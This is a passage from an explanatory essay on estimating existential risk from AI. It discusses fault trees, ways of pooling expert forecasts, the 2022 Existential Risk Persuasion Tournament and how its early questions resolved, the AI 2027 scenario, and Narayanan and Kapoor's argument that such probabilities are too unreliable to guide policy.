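Because each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, the method accounts for the connections between steps, which Nate Silver missed when he multiplied Trump's chances. But it depends on the forecaster really imagining a world in which up to five uncertain things have already happened, and it follows only one route to disaster. To cover several routes, engineers draw a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure and branches back to its causes. Some branches require all the causes below them, while others require only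 one. Beard and colleagues think a *Bayesian network*, which also records how the causes affect each other, would handle complicated systems better. When they wrote in 2020, nobody had applied one directly to existential risk.

### Pooling judgements

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources, and 45 percent of them, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion. Pooling opinions cancels some of the mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a mistake that everyone shares.

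The group's forecast can also depend on whether the answers are pooled before or after they are multiplied. Suppose three people put the chance that superintelligent AI arrives at 90, 60 and 5 percent, and the chance of extinction if it does at 1, 30 and 60 percent. The median answers are 60 and 30 percent, which multiply to 18 percent. But multiplying each person's two answers first gives overall forecasts of 0.9, 18 and 3 percent, with a median of 3 percent. A report could truthfully present either 18 or 3 percent as the group's view.

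The wording of the question affects forecasts even more. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Firms would need time to adopt such machines, but 69 years seems long for that. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median date for the first question was 2060.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, found an even larger effect when it surveyed members of the American public. As titotal reports, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5 percent that humanity would die out by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times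 lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts, since most had already thought about the risk, but the researchers had not tested that.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute made its most ambitious attempt to pool judgements in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main steps:

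1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and then forecast again.

Forecasters who correctly predict human extinction can't be paid for it, and feedback on other long-range questions takes decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly for these reasons. The organisers therefore mostly rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and good guesses about what other participants would say, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. Rewarding such guesses is called *reciprocal scoring*, and the hope is that people who think hard about a question will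 converge on the truth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians. The last row covers AI alone, and the experts in that row are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

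Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if people updated their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

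Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime, and another had wanted calls instead of written comments. According to a reader of the full report, half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The 3 percent figure therefore comes from experts who were willing to spend months on this subject, and a different sample might have given a different number.

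People who were good at guessing others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. They might have understood the arguments better, but it is also easier to guess the views of a group you roughly agree with, and most of the group gave low estimates. The result is therefore weak evidence that the low estimates are right.

### How the first questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI.

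| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results probably surprised people for the same reason: language models improved faster than expected. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by roughly 2 or 4 to 1. If the four tests were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

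The experts did worse on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both AI and energy, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

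Neither group's typical member beat a formula that extended the current trend. The formula had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical member's, but it did not clearly beat the formula.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts were more credible. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. One established way of pooling experts' forecasts gives more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers, but using it here would hardly change the estimate of extinction risk.

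In 2026 the institute reached a similar conclusion about a newer panel of experts who regularly answer questions about AI. It judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

### What a gold medal is worth

The olympiad result also settled a bet. In 2022 Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, and they looked for a question that might divide them and would be answered early enough to matter. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Christiano gave it 8 percent. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano calculated how much weight someone who had trusted them equally should give each of them afterward. If AI succeeded, that person should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, since 16 is twice 8. If it failed,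 they should give Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky, since 92 divided by 84 is about 1.1.

AI succeeded, so by this rule Yudkowsky's weight doubled. That is a small gain for winning a bet on an event both men had thought unlikely, and Christiano said it would also be reasonable not to update much. Two people with very different views of the future may still make similar forecasts about the next three years.

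The result was also much less surprising by the time it arrived. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that a model already on sale solved one medium-difficulty problem from the same olympiad and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones. Someone who had followed AI closely until mid-2025 already knew most of what could be learned from the medal. If she had updated on those earlier models and then also made the full adjustment that the medal would have justified in 2022, she would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

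### A scenario that ran too fast

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very rapidly. They drew on trend extrapolations and on models of how much AI would speed up its own development. They later judged that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. A later estimate was closer to 75 percent. At those rates, events that take two years in the scenario would take about 37 and 32 months, respectively.

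Progress was faster than the 2022 panel expected and slower than the 2025 scenario described. Both methods can also err in the other direction. The same panel was much too optimistic about carbon capture, and Cotra's 2020 causal model gave later dates than newer data support. The panel's and the scenario's forecasts were made three years apart and cover different things, so we can't get an accurate forecast by averaging them.

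A planner who had been using the superforecasters' numbers for AI should now expect faster progress than they predicted. If she had been using the dates in *AI 2027*, she should lengthen the intervals by a third to a half, and perhaps more for the later ones, which depend on AI speeding up research as the scenario assumes.

Neither correction changes an estimate of extinction risk much. Faster progress mostly affects Carlsmith's first step, whether capable systems arrive in time. Raising that step from 65 to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged moves his total from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. The larger disagreements are about later steps, such as how hard it is to make a capable system safe, and olympiad results don't resolve them.

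### Are such numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on any of these figures. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can point to past cases, derive the probability from a model they both trust, or ask the sceptic to rely on her judgement because she has been right before.

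They accept that similarity is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is accurate enough to set a premium. But they do not think anyone can use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

Scientists have a usable model of asteroid risk. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones happen, because the frequency of impacts is related to their size in a regular way. Scientists also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI developers, governments and future AI systems will behave.

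That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to how widely answers varied in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons, they found ordinary speculation and no quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster.

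Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts what people may build owes them reasons they could accept, and a stranger's hunch is not such a reason, even when it is expressed as a precise number. They accept forecasting as research and would welcome forecasts of AI's economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. They seem right that there is no tested model, but whether a forecaster's track record could ever replace one depends on a more technical claim.

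### Can a record expose an inflated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether she systematically overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, but never goes below 1 percent.

Forecasters are usually scored in one of two ways. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score.

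These figures assume that the two people forecast different events, so one may score better just because she got easier questions. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck disappears, because they give identical forecasts 99 percent of the time and their scores can differ only on the remaining 1 percent.

Call the cautious forecaster's minimum *m*, here 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, the better forecaster's average advantage per question is about *m*²/4, and the standard deviation of that advantage is about *m*/2. For a 95 percent chance of being ahead, the total advantage has to be about 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which gives

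number of questions = (1.645 × 2/*m*)² ≈ 108,000

If every question has a true probability below 1 percent, and so is in the range where the two forecasters differ, the number falls by another factor of a hundred.

| Score | Different events | Same events | Same events, all below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100,000,000 | about 110,000 | about 1,100 |
| Brier | about 1,000,000,000,000 | about 80,000 | about 800 |

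An even simpler check can detect large overestimates. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1 percent were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance of that. Insurers and safety engineers deal with enough rare events to use this check, so they can detect some inflated tail risks.

The claim does hold for extinction, however. There are not 300 separate opportunities for AI to wipe out humanity, and if it did so once, nobody would be left to record the result. Researchers could test forecasters on a thousand questions about floods, bank failures and rare diseases to find out who is good at estimating small probabilities in general. But they would then have to assume that this skill carries over to AI, which is the point in dispute.

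Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to stay near the top of her range. This effect is real, but it does not always distort the forecast. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505 percent. That is about half the higher figure and about fifty times the lower, and it is also the right probability to use when deciding whether a precaution is worth taking.

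### What happens without a number

People who defend these estimates reply that words hide disagreements too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They would reserve "optimist" for someone about a thousand times less worried, and they use her remark to show that people misread numbers. But if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, nobody would have noticed that she meant something different by the word.

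Two people who give different probabilities for a catastrophe can also look for an earlier event whose outcome would narrow their disagreement. The catastrophe may be unique, but the events leading up to it need not be. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that an AI system will shut down a city's power supply within five years, and a sceptic gives 1 percent. Someone who had trusted them equally should favour the worried forecaster by 80 to 1 if the shutdown happens, and the sceptic by about 5 to 1 if it doesn't.

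Near misses can serve the same purpose. Beard and colleagues give the example of a 0.4 percent chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size strikes the Earth. There is a 67 percent chance that a century passes without a strike, so a century of records could easily mislead. But if ten such asteroids pass close by for every one that hits, the chance of a century without a close pass is less than 2 percent, so astronomers who count close passes would almost certainly notice the danger.

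Good precursors have been hard to find for AI. The tournament's most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions, and an outcome can't favour either side when both gave it the same probability. The next large batch of questions does not resolve until 2030. One of them may be more useful because the forecasts differ. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level general AI exists, while experts gave 9 percent.

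Decisions about a risk imply an estimate of it, even when the people deciding refuse to give one. A government that turns down a £5 million precaution against £100 million of damage is acting as if the chance of damage were below 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

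They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a respectable principle, and a government can use it to decide what to do when the evidence is poor, but it is no reason to think the danger is small. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader replied that policies should also help if the risk is high.

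Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for the sudden arrival of very capable AI in the same way. This works well for cheap preparations such as writing an emergency plan. But when planners only have the money for one of two expensive preparations, they still have to judge which scenario is more likely.

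They also point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help a government judge whether any particular action would change that chance. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers argued that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk of extinction from asteroids would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. We can at least work out what would happen with asteroids if nobody acted, but it is hard to say what "nobody acted" would mean for AI, since companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

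Forecasters can partly avoid this by giving two numbers, one for the risk with a policy and one for the risk without it. Suppose the median AI expert and the median superforecaster both believed that a new testing rule would cut the risk from AI by a third. The expert would expect the risk to fall by 1 percentage point, and the superforecaster would expect it to fall by about 0.13 points. Both would think the rule helps, but the expert would think it was worth paying about eight times as much for it.
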